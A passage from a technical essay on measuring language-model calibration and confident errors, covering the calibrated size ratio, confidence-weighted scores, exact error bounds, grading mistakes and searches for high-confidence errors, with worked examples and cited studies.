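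The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves, because right answers are not in the denominator. If Claude Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention in every 100 questions with a right answer, its rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra right answer would therefore add 0.10 points to the index for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination, which is hard to defend. A penalty based on wrong answers as a share of all questions would avoid this problem.

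Other companies use the term "hallucination rate" for other quantities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later, while Artificial Analysis measured 51%. Such a large gap probably reflects different questions and definitions more than a disagreement about the model.

The hallucination rate is weak evidence about calibration because the test records no confidences. With the same confidences and calibration gaps, the model in the running example would have a rate of 1.6% if it answered only when its confidence was above 0.9, and 100% if it answered everything. The test's scoring favours answering everything, with a net score of 41 instead of 17, because every answer has a confidence above 0.5. GPT-6 Astra's 51% rate could therefore come from overconfidence, or from a policy of guessing even when its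 confidence is appropriately low. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate shows that it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. This is valuable to a user who can't check the answers, but it could reflect either good judgement or excessive caution. Repeating the same questions with stated confidence targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 would help distinguish these explanations.

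## Scores that weight an error by the confidence behind it

A threshold treats all accepted mistakes alike, whether the model gave them a confidence of 0.9 or 0.9999. Several scores instead weight a mistake more heavily the higher the model's confidence. The calibrated size ratio (CSR), which Martin-Maroto and colleagues proposed in May 2026, is the most sensitive of these to the confidence tail. It needs no threshold or bins.

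### The calibrated size ratio

Each wrong answer counts 1/(1 − confidence), and each right answer counts zero. The CSR is the average over all N answers:

CSR = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1/(1 − confidenceᵢ), summed over the wrong answers.

A mistake at 0.5 counts 2, a mistake at 0.9 counts 10 and a mistake at 0.99 counts 100.

With these weights, a calibrated model has an expected CSR of 1 for any mix of confidence levels. At confidence c, it gets a share 1 − c of its answers wrong, and each error has weight 1/(1 − c), so the average per answer is (1 − c)/(1 − c) = 1. Overconfidence raises the CSR above 1, and underconfidence lowers it below 1.

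| Group | Answers | Wrong answers | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1,800 | 2.22 | 4,000 |
| B | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| C | 1,800 | 90 | 20 | 1,800 |
| D | 200 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |

In the running example, the total weight is 13,800, so the CSR is 13,800 / 10,000 = 1.38. Martin-Maroto and colleagues interpret this as how many times larger the data set would have to be for a calibrated model to make the same errors. A calibrated model makes one error in every 100 answers at 0.99, so it would need 4,000 such answers to make the 40 errors that group D has in 200. The larger data set would have a different mix of answers, because only group D would have to grow, by a factor of 20.

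Group D's CSR is 20, the ratio of its actual errors to the errors its confidence implies. The overall CSR is the average of the groups' ratios, weighted by each group's share of the answers (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38). This weighting dilutes a small group, as it does in the ECE, but group D's ratio of 20 still raises the CSR from 1 to 1.38, while its gap of 0.19 adds only 0.0038 to the ECE.

The weights also explain the proof that the ECE can be below 1/N while the CSR exceeds any bound. The proof uses a data set with at least one wrong answer. One wrong answer has a confidence of 1 − δ, and all the other answers have confidences that match the accuracy in every bin, so their ECE is zero. The wrong answer adds (1 − δ)/N to the ECE, which is always less than 1/N, but it adds 1/(Nδ) to the CSR, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. In the running example, one extra mistake at a confidence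 of 0.99999999 would raise the ECE from 0.0038 to 0.0039 and the CSR from 1.38 to about 10,000.

That mistake would be strong evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated model gets only one in 100 million answers wrong at that confidence level. But the user would receive just one more wrong answer. The CSR reflects how surprising the errors are, not how much harm they do.

### Separating overconfidence from chance

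Even a calibrated model's CSR varies by chance. An answer at confidence c adds nothing with probability c and 1/(1 − c) otherwise, which gives it a variance of c/(1 − c). The standard deviation of the CSR is therefore

σ = (1/N) × √( Σᵢ confidenceᵢ / (1 − confidenceᵢ) ),

summed over all answers, right and wrong. In the running example σ is 0.027, so a CSR of 1.38 is about 14 standard deviations above 1. On the same data, noise from groups A and B hid group D's errors in the cutoff calibration error. Those two groups produce only 24% of the variance in the CSR.

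Martin-Maroto and colleagues use the normal curve to convert the number of standard deviations into a "risk probability", which they describe as the probability that the confidence scores are risky. This number is 1 minus a p-value. The p-value is the chance that a calibrated model would have a CSR at least as high as the one observed. Subtracting it from 1 does not give the chance that the model is overconfident or unsafe.

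Their own results show how misleading the name can be. For one classifier of breast tumours, the CSR was only 0.06 standard deviations above 1, which is ordinary for a calibrated model, but the risk probability was 52%. Their tables give 0% for any CSR below 1, so the risk probability jumps from 0% to 50% as the CSR passes 1. It also depends on the amount of data. A CSR of 1.07 on 50,000 test answers from a particle physics data set gave a risk probability of 99.7%, while a CSR of 2.49 on the 114 test answers about tumours (after recalibration) gave 91%.

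The normal curve is unreliable when a few extremely confident answers dominate the score. A bound based on e-values doesn't need it. E-values are non-negative quantities that average at most 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) gives an e-value for a single forecast with a parameter q, and setting q to 0 produces the CSR's term for one answer. An average of e-values is also an e-value, so by Markov's inequality, a calibrated model has a CSR of k or more with a probability of at most 1/k.

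Henzi and colleagues explain e-values as bets against calibration. Suppose a sceptic stakes $1 on each answer being wrong, at odds that would be fair if the model's confidence were accurate. If an answer given with 0.99 confidence is wrong, the bet returns $100. The CSR is the sceptic's average return per dollar staked. In the running example, the sceptic stakes $10,000 and gets back $13,800.

The bound is weak for moderate scores. For a CSR of 1.38, it allows a p-value as high as 0.72, while the normal curve gives one of practically zero. The bound is more useful for very large scores, where the normal curve is least reliable. A calibrated model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a CSR of 10,000 or more.

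### Tests on artificial data

To test the CSR, Martin-Maroto and colleagues generated artificial answers whose true accuracy they knew at every confidence level. They drew confidences from ten distributions, some spread evenly and others crowded near 0 or 1. They then generated right and wrong answers under eight rules, ranging from perfect calibration to an accuracy of half the stated confidence.

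With calibrated data, the normal curve predicts that the CSR will be more than one standard deviation above 1 in 15.9% of runs and more than three standard deviations above 1 in 0.13%. In 3,000 runs with between 100 and 100,000 answers each, the actual rates were 9.8% and 0.57%. False alarms of more than three standard deviations were rare, but about four times as common as predicted. The CSR is skewed because a calibrated model usually makes no mistakes at its very highest confidences, which leaves the score slightly below 1, while an occasional mistake there raises it sharply.

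According to the paper, the false alarm rate approaches the theoretical rate as the data set grows. The improvement is slow. At three standard deviations, there were seven false alarms in 1,000 runs with 100 answers, seven with 10,000 answers and three with 100,000 answers.

The CSR detected severe overconfidence almost every time. When accuracy was half the stated confidence, at least 99% of runs with 1,000 answers exceeded the threshold of three standard deviations, regardless of how the confidences were distributed. In a milder case, answers with confidence c had an accuracy of 1 − √(1 − c), so those at 0.99 confidence were right 90% of the time. All 100 runs exceeded the threshold when the confidences were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, but only 26 did when they were concentrated near 1. In the second set of runs, average confidence was 86% and accuracy was 69%, so comparing the two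 averages would have revealed the overconfidence.

Answers with confidence extremely close to 1 cause this failure because they inflate σ even when they are correct. One answer at 0.999999 adds as much to the variance as about 10,000 answers at 0.99. For the crowded distribution, the theoretical standard deviation is infinite, so the normal curve doesn't become accurate even in very large samples. Martin-Maroto and colleagues describe the CSR's ability to detect overconfidence as near-perfect, but this overstates it for models whose confidences crowd near 1, as those of many language models do.

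### Fifteen real data sets

The same researchers trained XGBoost classifiers on fifteen real data sets, ten with two classes and five with more. They recalibrated each classifier on held-out data with isotonic regression and with Platt scaling, and computed the CSR on separate test data.

| Confidence scores | CSR more than 1σ above 1 | CSR more than 3σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
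| After isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| After Platt scaling | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

One standard deviation is a low threshold that about two of fifteen calibrated models would exceed by chance, so the three that exceed it after Platt scaling are not concerning. One of the three is the model for a wine-quality data set, whose figures are identical in all three rows, which suggests that recalibration had no effect on it.

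The results for isotonic regression are more extreme, with CSRs of up to 2.6 million. Very few errors can produce such scores, because the researchers capped every confidence at 1 − 10⁻⁸, so a mistake at the cap counts as 100 million. The published scores and standard deviations imply that about 980 of the 50,000 answers in the particle physics data reached the cap, and that one of them was wrong. That mistake raised the CSR from 1.07 to 2,001, even though the ECE fell from 0.011 to 0.004.

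A more serious problem appears in the tumour data, where isotonic regression gave maximum confidence to 111 of the 114 test answers, including all three of the classifier's mistakes. By contrast, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about half of the 10,000 answers received maximum confidence, and all of those were correct. A huge CSR therefore proves that the model gave maximum confidence to at least one wrong answer, but the number of such answers and the accuracy at maximum confidence are more informative than the score.

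### Why isotonic regression creates certainties

Isotonic regression sorts the held-out answers by confidence and gives each a value of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then fits the step curve that never decreases as confidence rises and has the smallest total squared distance from these values. The usual algorithm merges neighbouring steps whenever the later one is lower, and sets the merged step to the average of all the values in it.

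Every answer with higher confidence than the most confident mistake is right, so these answers all have the value 1 and the algorithm does not merge them with anything lower. The top step is therefore exactly 1, even if it contains only one answer. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes an implementation that also gives the top step's value to any new answer whose original confidence is higher than all those in the held-out data.

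If the true accuracy near the top is 95%, an average of 19 right answers lie above the most confident mistake, and isotonic regression gives them a confidence of 100% instead of 95%. In the running example, if group D's confidences differed slightly from one another, an average of four answers at the top of the group would get a confidence of 100%, even though one in five of the group's answers is wrong.

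The held-out data can't reveal this problem. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) describes the same overfitting at both ends of the scale and suggests inspecting the highest and lowest steps and, where necessary, merging them with their neighbours by hand.

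The logarithmic score, an older measure, gives a right answer a penalty of −ln(confidence) and a wrong answer a penalty of −ln(1 − confidence). The penalty for a mistake is therefore 0.8 at a confidence of 0.55, 4.6 at 0.99 and infinite at 1. At confidences below 1, this penalty grows much more slowly than the CSR's weight, rising by only 2.3 each time 1 − confidence falls by a factor of ten.

Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) used this score to compare recalibration methods in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*. They recalibrated six kinds of classifier with 1,000 held-out cases from an income data set, and isotonic regression had an infinite average loss for all six. Platt scaling, in the form its inventor recommends, can't have an infinite loss because its outputs never reach 0 or 1. With 100 positive cases in the held-out data, its highest possible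 output is 101/102, or about 0.99.

Vovk and colleagues also tested their own method, which fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the case were positive and once as if it were negative, and combines the results. Its loss was lower than Platt scaling's for all six classifiers. A reviewer of their paper suggested a simpler remedy, adding one invented wrong answer at the top of the scale and one invented right answer at the bottom before fitting. If 19 right answers lie above the most confident mistake, the top step is then 19/20 = 0.95 instead of 1. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes the common practice of moving outputs of 0 and 1 inward by a small fixed amount. The reviewer's remedy seems preferable because it accounts for how much data supports the top step.

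### Confidences of exactly 1

The CSR is undefined if any answer has a confidence of 1, since a mistake there would count 1/0. An infinite score would be reasonable in that a single mistake at certainty is enough to reject calibration, as Henzi and colleagues point out, but it would not distinguish a model that makes one such mistake from a model that makes thousands. Right answers at 1 are a problem too. A model that gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would be perfectly calibrated, but the formula would give its error rate instead of 1.

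Language models often state complete certainty, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's test. Capping the confidences produces a finite score, but that score depends largely on the cap. About 14% of Gemini's answers were mistakes stated at 100. These alone would contribute 14 to the CSR with a cap of 0.99, 144 with a cap of 0.999 and 14 million with a cap of 1 − 10⁻⁸. For a model that states whole percentages, 0.995 is a defensible cap, because a reply of 100 could be a rounded 99.5. With that cap, the mistakes would contribute 29. Evaluators have to choose the cap in advance and publish it with the score.

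Some models state near-certainty almost every time. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that the language model Apple runs on its devices stated an average confidence of 98.8%. Of its factual answers, 68% were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

A lower bound that Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove gives a rough idea of the CSR in such cases:

CSR ≥ (1 − accuracy) / (1 − average confidence of the wrong answers).

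Apple's model was about as confident when wrong as when right (its AUROC was 0.47), so its CSR must be above 50. But its ECE of 0.70 already clearly shows that it is overconfident. The CSR is more useful when only a small minority of answers are overconfident, as in the running example.

### Underconfidence elsewhere can hide the tail

The CSR is an average, so underconfidence at one level can offset overconfidence at another. If group A in the running example were right 80% of the time and group B 85%, their mistakes would have a total weight of about 4,180 instead of 8,000. The CSR would be 0.998, almost exactly the value expected under calibration, although group D would still make 40 errors where 2 are expected. The risk probability would be 0%. ECE would reflect the miscalibration by rising to 0.144, but nearly all of that would come from the underconfidence in groups A and B.

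Computing the CSR only for answers above a confidence threshold removes the problem. For answers with confidence of 0.9 or above, the CSR is 2.9, which is 16 standard deviations above 1, and changes to groups A and B don't affect it. The evaluator has to choose the threshold in advance, which loses one of the CSR's advantages, but the result is much easier to interpret.

Like an ECE of zero, a CSR of 1 doesn't mean that the confidences are useful, since every answer could have the same confidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting confidence-weighted accuracy, the share of the model's total confidence that falls on right answers. In the running example, it is 0.738 and plain accuracy is 0.707. This measure can't replace the CSR in the tail, since calibrating group D would raise it only to 0.743. On the fifteen real data sets, its average was highest after isotonic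 regression, the method that created the false certainties.

### Confidence-weighted selective accuracy

Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, or Don't Predict*, combine a threshold with weights for confidence. Their confidence-weighted selective accuracy (CWSA) accepts the answers at or above a threshold τ and gives each a weight of

(confidence − τ) / (1 − τ),

which rises from 0 at the threshold to 1 at full confidence. The score adds the weights of the right answers, subtracts the weights of the wrong ones, and divides by the number of accepted answers.

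At a threshold of 0.9, answers in group C of the running example have a weight of 0.5 and those in group D a weight of 0.9. The score is

(0.5 × (1,710 − 90) + 0.9 × (160 − 40)) / 2,000 = 0.459.

If group D were calibrated, it would be 0.493. The difference is small because the weight of a mistake can't exceed 1, however confident the model was, and group D makes up only a tenth of the accepted answers.

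A more serious flaw is that CWSA rewards overconfidence. At any given confidence, a right answer adds as much to the score as a wrong answer subtracts, so raising the confidence of any group that is right more than half the time improves the score. If the model raised group C's confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 without getting any more answers right, CWSA would improve from 0.459 to 0.783. The CSR would rise from 1.38 to 2.10, correctly showing that the model had become more overconfident.

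Shahnazari and colleagues tested their score, CWSA, on simulated models, including one designed to be calibrated and another to be overconfident. At a threshold of 0.9, the overconfident model scored 0.494 and the calibrated one 0.320, even though 5.7% of the first model's accepted answers were wrong, compared with 1.6% of the second's. The labels are also doubtful, because the "overconfident" model had an ECE of only 0.007, while the "calibrated" one had an ECE of 0.13. The simulation therefore provides little support for the claim that CWSA detects overconfidence. A variant called CWSA+ counts only correct answers, so the confidence behind a mistake has no effect on it.

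### Overconfidence error

An earlier score keeps the bins of ECE but ignores underconfidence. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, define the overconfidence error as

OE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × confₘ × max(confₘ − accₘ, 0).

Bins where accuracy is at least as high as confidence add nothing to the overconfidence error, so underconfidence in one bin can't offset overconfidence in another. If groups A and B in the running example were right 80% and 85% of the time, the overconfidence error would stay at 0.0038, while the CSR would fall to about 1.

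The extra factor, confₘ, is meant to make confident errors count more, but it has little effect. It is never greater than 1, so the overconfidence error can't exceed the ECE. Between confidences of 0.55 and 0.99, the factor rises only 1.8-fold, while the weight of a mistake in the CSR rises 45-fold. Group D is as hard to see in the overconfidence error as in the ECE.

Because the overconfidence error ignores underconfidence, a model can also achieve a perfect score by understating its confidence. Thulasidasan and colleagues studied a training method called mixup, in which a classifier learns from blends of two images and their labels. As they strengthened the blending, the overconfidence error kept falling, but the ECE eventually rose because the classifiers had become underconfident.

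## Finding and counting rare confident errors

Every metric for the confidence tail depends on counting a few errors in a small group of answers. In the running example, 10,000 questions produce only 200 answers at 0.99 confidence, and a calibrated model would get about two of them wrong. Chance can easily double a count that small, and a few grading mistakes can outnumber the real errors.

### How many answers it takes

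The usual margin of error, which assumes a normal distribution, fails when errors are rare. If an evaluator finds no errors in a sample of answers, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

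The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead. For k errors in n answers, its upper end is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. For group D, with 40 errors in 200 answers, the interval runs from 14.7% to 26.2%, far above the 1% that a confidence of 0.99 implies.

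Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because the exact interval is often wider than necessary. But their main simulations drew the true accuracy uniformly from 0 to 1, so few of the simulated models had error rates near zero. The exact interval is safer for such models. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound would put the error rate below 1% after 268 answers without an error, but a model with a true error rate of 1% has a 6.8% chance of answering all 268 correctly, which is more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow.

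A model with error rate p gets n answers in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of the n answers is wrong, setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is about 3/n (the rule of three). The last column of the table shows how many questions an evaluator would have to ask if only 2% of answers passed the threshold.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free answers needed | Questions needed at 2% coverage |
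|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.5 million |

Even if all 200 answers in group D had been right, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.5%, so 10,000 questions are too few to show that a confidence of 0.99 is justified. Reaching a 1% bound takes 299 answers with no errors, 473 with one error, or 628 with two. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting 299 answers in a row right.

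*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) shows how to report a test with no failures. Its system, which uses language models to translate plain English into an engineering notation, succeeded in all 604 test cases. The paper reports a failure rate below about 0.5% and limits that claim to cases like those in the test.

Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the error rate of one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluation needs about 3,679 trials per model. At 2% coverage, collecting that many high-confidence answers would take about 184,000 questions per model.

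Severe overconfidence takes far fewer answers to detect. Among 20 answers at 0.99, a calibrated model has a 0.1% chance of making three or more errors, while a random 20 from group D would contain that many about 79% of the time. A small test can therefore reveal severe overconfidence in the tail, but it can't show that the tail is safe. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) focuses on moderate coverage because results at low coverage are noisy. This is reasonable for comparing systems but leaves the model's most confident answers unexamined.

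### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

The 95% guarantee applies only to a group that the evaluator chose before learning which answers were wrong. It does not hold if the evaluator reports the worst of many confidence ranges, because chance inflates that result just as it inflates the maximum over bins.

Suppose a calibrated model gives 2,000 answers at a confidence of about 0.99, and an evaluator divides them into 20 ranges of 100. Each range should contain about one error. The chance that a particular range contains four or more is 1.8%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 31%. The ordinary 95% interval for four errors in 100 runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, which excludes the expected 1%, so an evaluator who found such a range would wrongly conclude that the model was overconfident there. Picking the threshold with the best-looking result causes the opposite mistake,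 because it makes the model's error rate look lower than it is.

The simplest solution is to choose the threshold on one half of the data and measure the error rate on the other. Another is to list all the candidate thresholds in advance and divide the 5% risk among them (the Bonferroni correction). *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, had 315 combinations of method, threshold and amount of calibration data, so it allowed each bound a risk of 0.05/315, or about 0.016%. There is then a 95% probability that all 315 bounds hold, so the evaluator can choose among them after seeing the results. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) uses the same correction and stresses that the list must not depend on the data.

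As with the margins for all bins at once, this correction has a fairly small effect. Correcting for 315 candidates raises the number of error-free answers needed to rule out an error rate of 1% from 299 to 871. Group D's overconfidence would still be detectable after the correction, with a lower bound of about 11%.

Some methods allow a threshold at every observed score. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) divides the risk by the number of calibration examples. With 2,000 examples, this raises the requirement to only 1,055 error-free answers. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), which sets thresholds for programs that check a language model's reasoning, leaves out the answer exactly at the threshold, as Gupta and Ramdas do at the edges of bins. Its proof also assumes that no two scores are equal, so a fixed list of thresholds is better for models that repeat the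 same few confidences.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the same answers are counted at several thresholds. For example, every answer above 0.95 is also above 0.9. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) therefore recommends a bootstrap, a simulation that accounts for this overlap. The bootstrap can give much narrower margins, but it depends on a normal approximation, which is least reliable when the tail contains only a few errors.

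### Repeated answers to the same question

Asking 30 questions ten times each gives less evidence than asking 300 different questions once each. If the model always gives the same answer to a question, 300 right answers show only that it got 30 questions right, and the upper bound on its error rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. If group D consisted of 20 questions asked ten times each, its 40 errors could come from four questions, in which case the interval would run from 5.7% to 43.7%.

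In practice, repeated answers are similar but not identical. A standard correction divides the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 8.2, so 300 answers are worth about 37 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and advises against putting the reduced number into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary from question to question, handles the correlation directly.

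Questions that share a text or a template cause the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for shared passages in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. When a model answers each question several times, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question and treating the average as one observation. This reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the randomness in which questions the test includes. If questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, unlimited repetition reduces the variance by only two thirds.

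The software library *evalci* (2026) handles repetition by resampling whole questions instead of single answers. This works when the data contain errors. If they contain none, neither will any resample, so the method can't provide an upper bound on the error rate. In that case, counting each question once and applying the rule of three gives an upper bound.

Reports should also make clear whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts with five responses to each. Four prompts led to at least one response that the graders judged harmful, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

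### Grading mistakes

Suppose a model gets 1% of its answers wrong, and a grader catches all of these errors but also marks 1% of the correct answers as wrong. Out of 10,000 answers, the grader marks 199 as wrong, but 99 of those, about half, are correct. If the model gets only 0.1% of its answers wrong, the grader marks about 110 as wrong, and only 10 of those are real errors.

Mistakes at this rate would add only one or two errors to the 40 in group D, but they can make a calibrated model look badly overconfident. At a confidence of 0.999, the grader would report 11 times as many errors as the confidence implies, giving a CSR of about 11 instead of 1.

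Evaluators should therefore regrade every apparent error in the tail. This is practical because there are few of them, 199 out of 10,000 in the first example. But one regrader may not be enough. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether medical cases involved an adverse event. By the study's estimate, a typical reviewer recognized 64% of real events and correctly cleared 83% of the other cases. A regrader with the same accuracy would remove about 82 of the 99 false errors but also dismiss about 36 of the 100 real ones. Checking a fact is usually easier than judging a medical case, but disputed answers still need several graders, who should not see the earlier grade or the model's confidence.

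Regrading only the apparent errors can lower the measured error rate but never raise it, because nobody rechecks the wrong answers that the grader accepted. Evaluators also need to regrade a random sample of the apparent successes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of trials that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

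The rule of three applies to this sample too. If 300 regraded successes are all correct, hidden errors could still make up 1% of the successes, which would equal the number of confirmed errors in the example. Reducing that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 regraded successes without finding an error. When the tail is as small as group D, it is easier to regrade everything.

The questions may be faulty. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) audited a test of AI agents on financial documents and found that two of the 41 questions were defective and that several conclusions depended on the grader.

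### Searching for confident errors

Finding rare errors by random sampling takes a lot of reviewing. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that detects hate speech with 95% accuracy. If 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hate speech page that the classifier had labeled harmless. Checking the least confident predictions finds more errors, but not the confident ones, which researchers in this field call "unknown unknowns".

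Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to find a classifier's confident errors. The workers submitted web pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong, and trusted reviewers checked the results. The payment for each error rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents. An early version failed because workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find. The researchers then created a separate task for each kind of error.

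For hate speech, 27% of the pages that workers submitted were errors, against 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the confidence scale. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The classifier had been 100% confident in its wrong answer for a quarter of the errors that the workers found. A new classifier could learn to recognize these errors, so they must have followed patterns.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes an automated search for confident errors. The method groups confident predictions by similar features and confidence, then favours sampling from groups that have already produced errors while still trying those it has rarely sampled. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it confidently labelled white dogs as cats. The search soon concentrated on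 white and brown dogs and rarely sampled white cats. It outperformed random sampling and several simpler strategies, but it depends on errors clustering in groups that the available features can distinguish.

The study counted any error above a confidence of 0.65 as a discovery. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, objected that many such errors are expected even from a calibrated model. They proposed dividing the number of errors found by the number expected under calibration. This ratio is 20 for group D, the same as its CSR. For the whole running example, the ratio is 1.01 and the CSR is 1.38, because the ratio gives confident errors no extra weight.

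*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) describes a search designed to make this ratio as high as possible. For each image, the search measures how much the pixels must change before the classifier changes its label, then compares the result with the average for images classified with similar confidence. A prediction that flips unusually easily may rest on a superficial feature, so the search sends those images to a human first. It can rank the images without their true labels or access to the classifier's internals.

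They tested it on three classifiers, each with a deliberate flaw. One was trained without any black cats, one was trained on colour photographs of faces but tested on greyscale ones, and one was trained for too long on pictures of footwear. The researchers recalibrated all three and ran each search 1,000 times, with 50 labels per run.

The new search had the highest average ratio on all three data sets. The reliability diagram for the cat and dog classifier showed very little overconfidence, but the search found four times as many errors as the confidences implied after 20 labels, and more than twice as many after 50. The other methods, including the one by Lakkaraju and colleagues, found about the expected number. Many of the errors were pale dogs, or dogs on pale backgrounds, that the classifier classified as cats. Averaging over all images had hidden this group of overconfident predictions.

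Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so this method doesn't transfer directly to language models. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) used artificial examples to reduce the most confident errors of BERT, an early language model, used as a classifier. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's search for groups of miscalibrated questions is a closer counterpart for recent models, though it needs many graded answers. Consistency checks may be more practical. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) used them on video, where an object that flickers in and out of view signals a mistake, and found errors as high as the 94th percentile of confidence. Contradictory answers to equivalent questions could similarly expose a language model's errors, since at least one of the answers must be wrong.

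### From search results to an error rate

If a search finds ten errors in 50 labelled answers, those errors are real, but 20% is not an estimate of the overall error rate. The search picked those 50 because they looked suspicious, and a pool of a million answers could contain only those ten errors or thousands. Bennette and colleagues acknowledge that a ratio above 1 proves overconfidence only for randomly drawn answers, so a high ratio from a search suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it. The 2025 paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* adds that such searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by looking in the wrong place.

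An unsuccessful search is just as hard to interpret. According to Kaur, an expert who tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last result, has run one trial, not 100. The trial's value as evidence depends on how often the same search succeeds against models with and without the flaw. If it succeeds against 90% of flawed models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failure cuts the odds that the model is flawed to a ninth of what they were, but if it succeeds against 90% of both, a failure leaves those odds unchanged.

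With weighted sampling, an evaluator can search for errors and still get a valid estimate of the error rate. The evaluator gives every answer a known chance of being checked, higher for suspicious answers but never zero, and then counts each error found as 1 divided by that chance. In the running example, an evaluator could check all 200 answers at 0.99 and a random tenth of the 1,800 at 0.95. This would find 40 errors in the first group and about nine in the second. Dividing 49 errors by 380 checked answers would give a misleading 12.9%. Counting each error in the second group as 10 gives an estimate of 40 + 9 × 10 = 130 errors in 2,000 answers, or 6.5%, which matches the true rate.

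The estimate for group D is now exact, but the estimate for the whole tail has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a simple random sample of 380. Weighting improves the overall estimate only when the suspicious answers contain most of the errors. Suppose 100,000 accepted answers include 100 errors, and a search flags 1,000 suspicious answers, which contain 80 of the errors. Checking those 1,000 and a random 2,000 of the rest estimates the total number of errors with a standard error of about 31, compared with 57 for a simple random sample of 3,000.

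The upper bound improves much less. The 2,000 ordinary answers will most likely contain no errors, but by the rule of three, the 99,000 they represent could still contain about 148. Adding the 80 errors already found gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the error rate, compared with 0.26% for a simple random sample of 3,000 with three errors.

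## How often language models are confidently wrong, and what reduces it

In recent tests, the share of a language model's most confident answers that were wrong ranged from about 5% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the models and questions, but some arises because researchers choose different thresholds, obtain confidence in different ways and divide the confident errors by different totals. Selective risk is confident errors as a share of accepted answers, the confident-error rate is their share of all answers, and the miss rate is their share of all wrong answers.

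### Six flagship models on financial documents

In September 2026, in a small single-author study from the company Toryx, Sánchez tested one leading model from each of six labs as a financial analyst. Each model had tools to search a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. It answered 41 questions three times each and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the easy version of the test, and many irrelevant ones as well in the hard version.

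In the hard version, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence. Of these, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or above, and only 15 were below 50. No model abstained, but the test gave no credit for abstaining.

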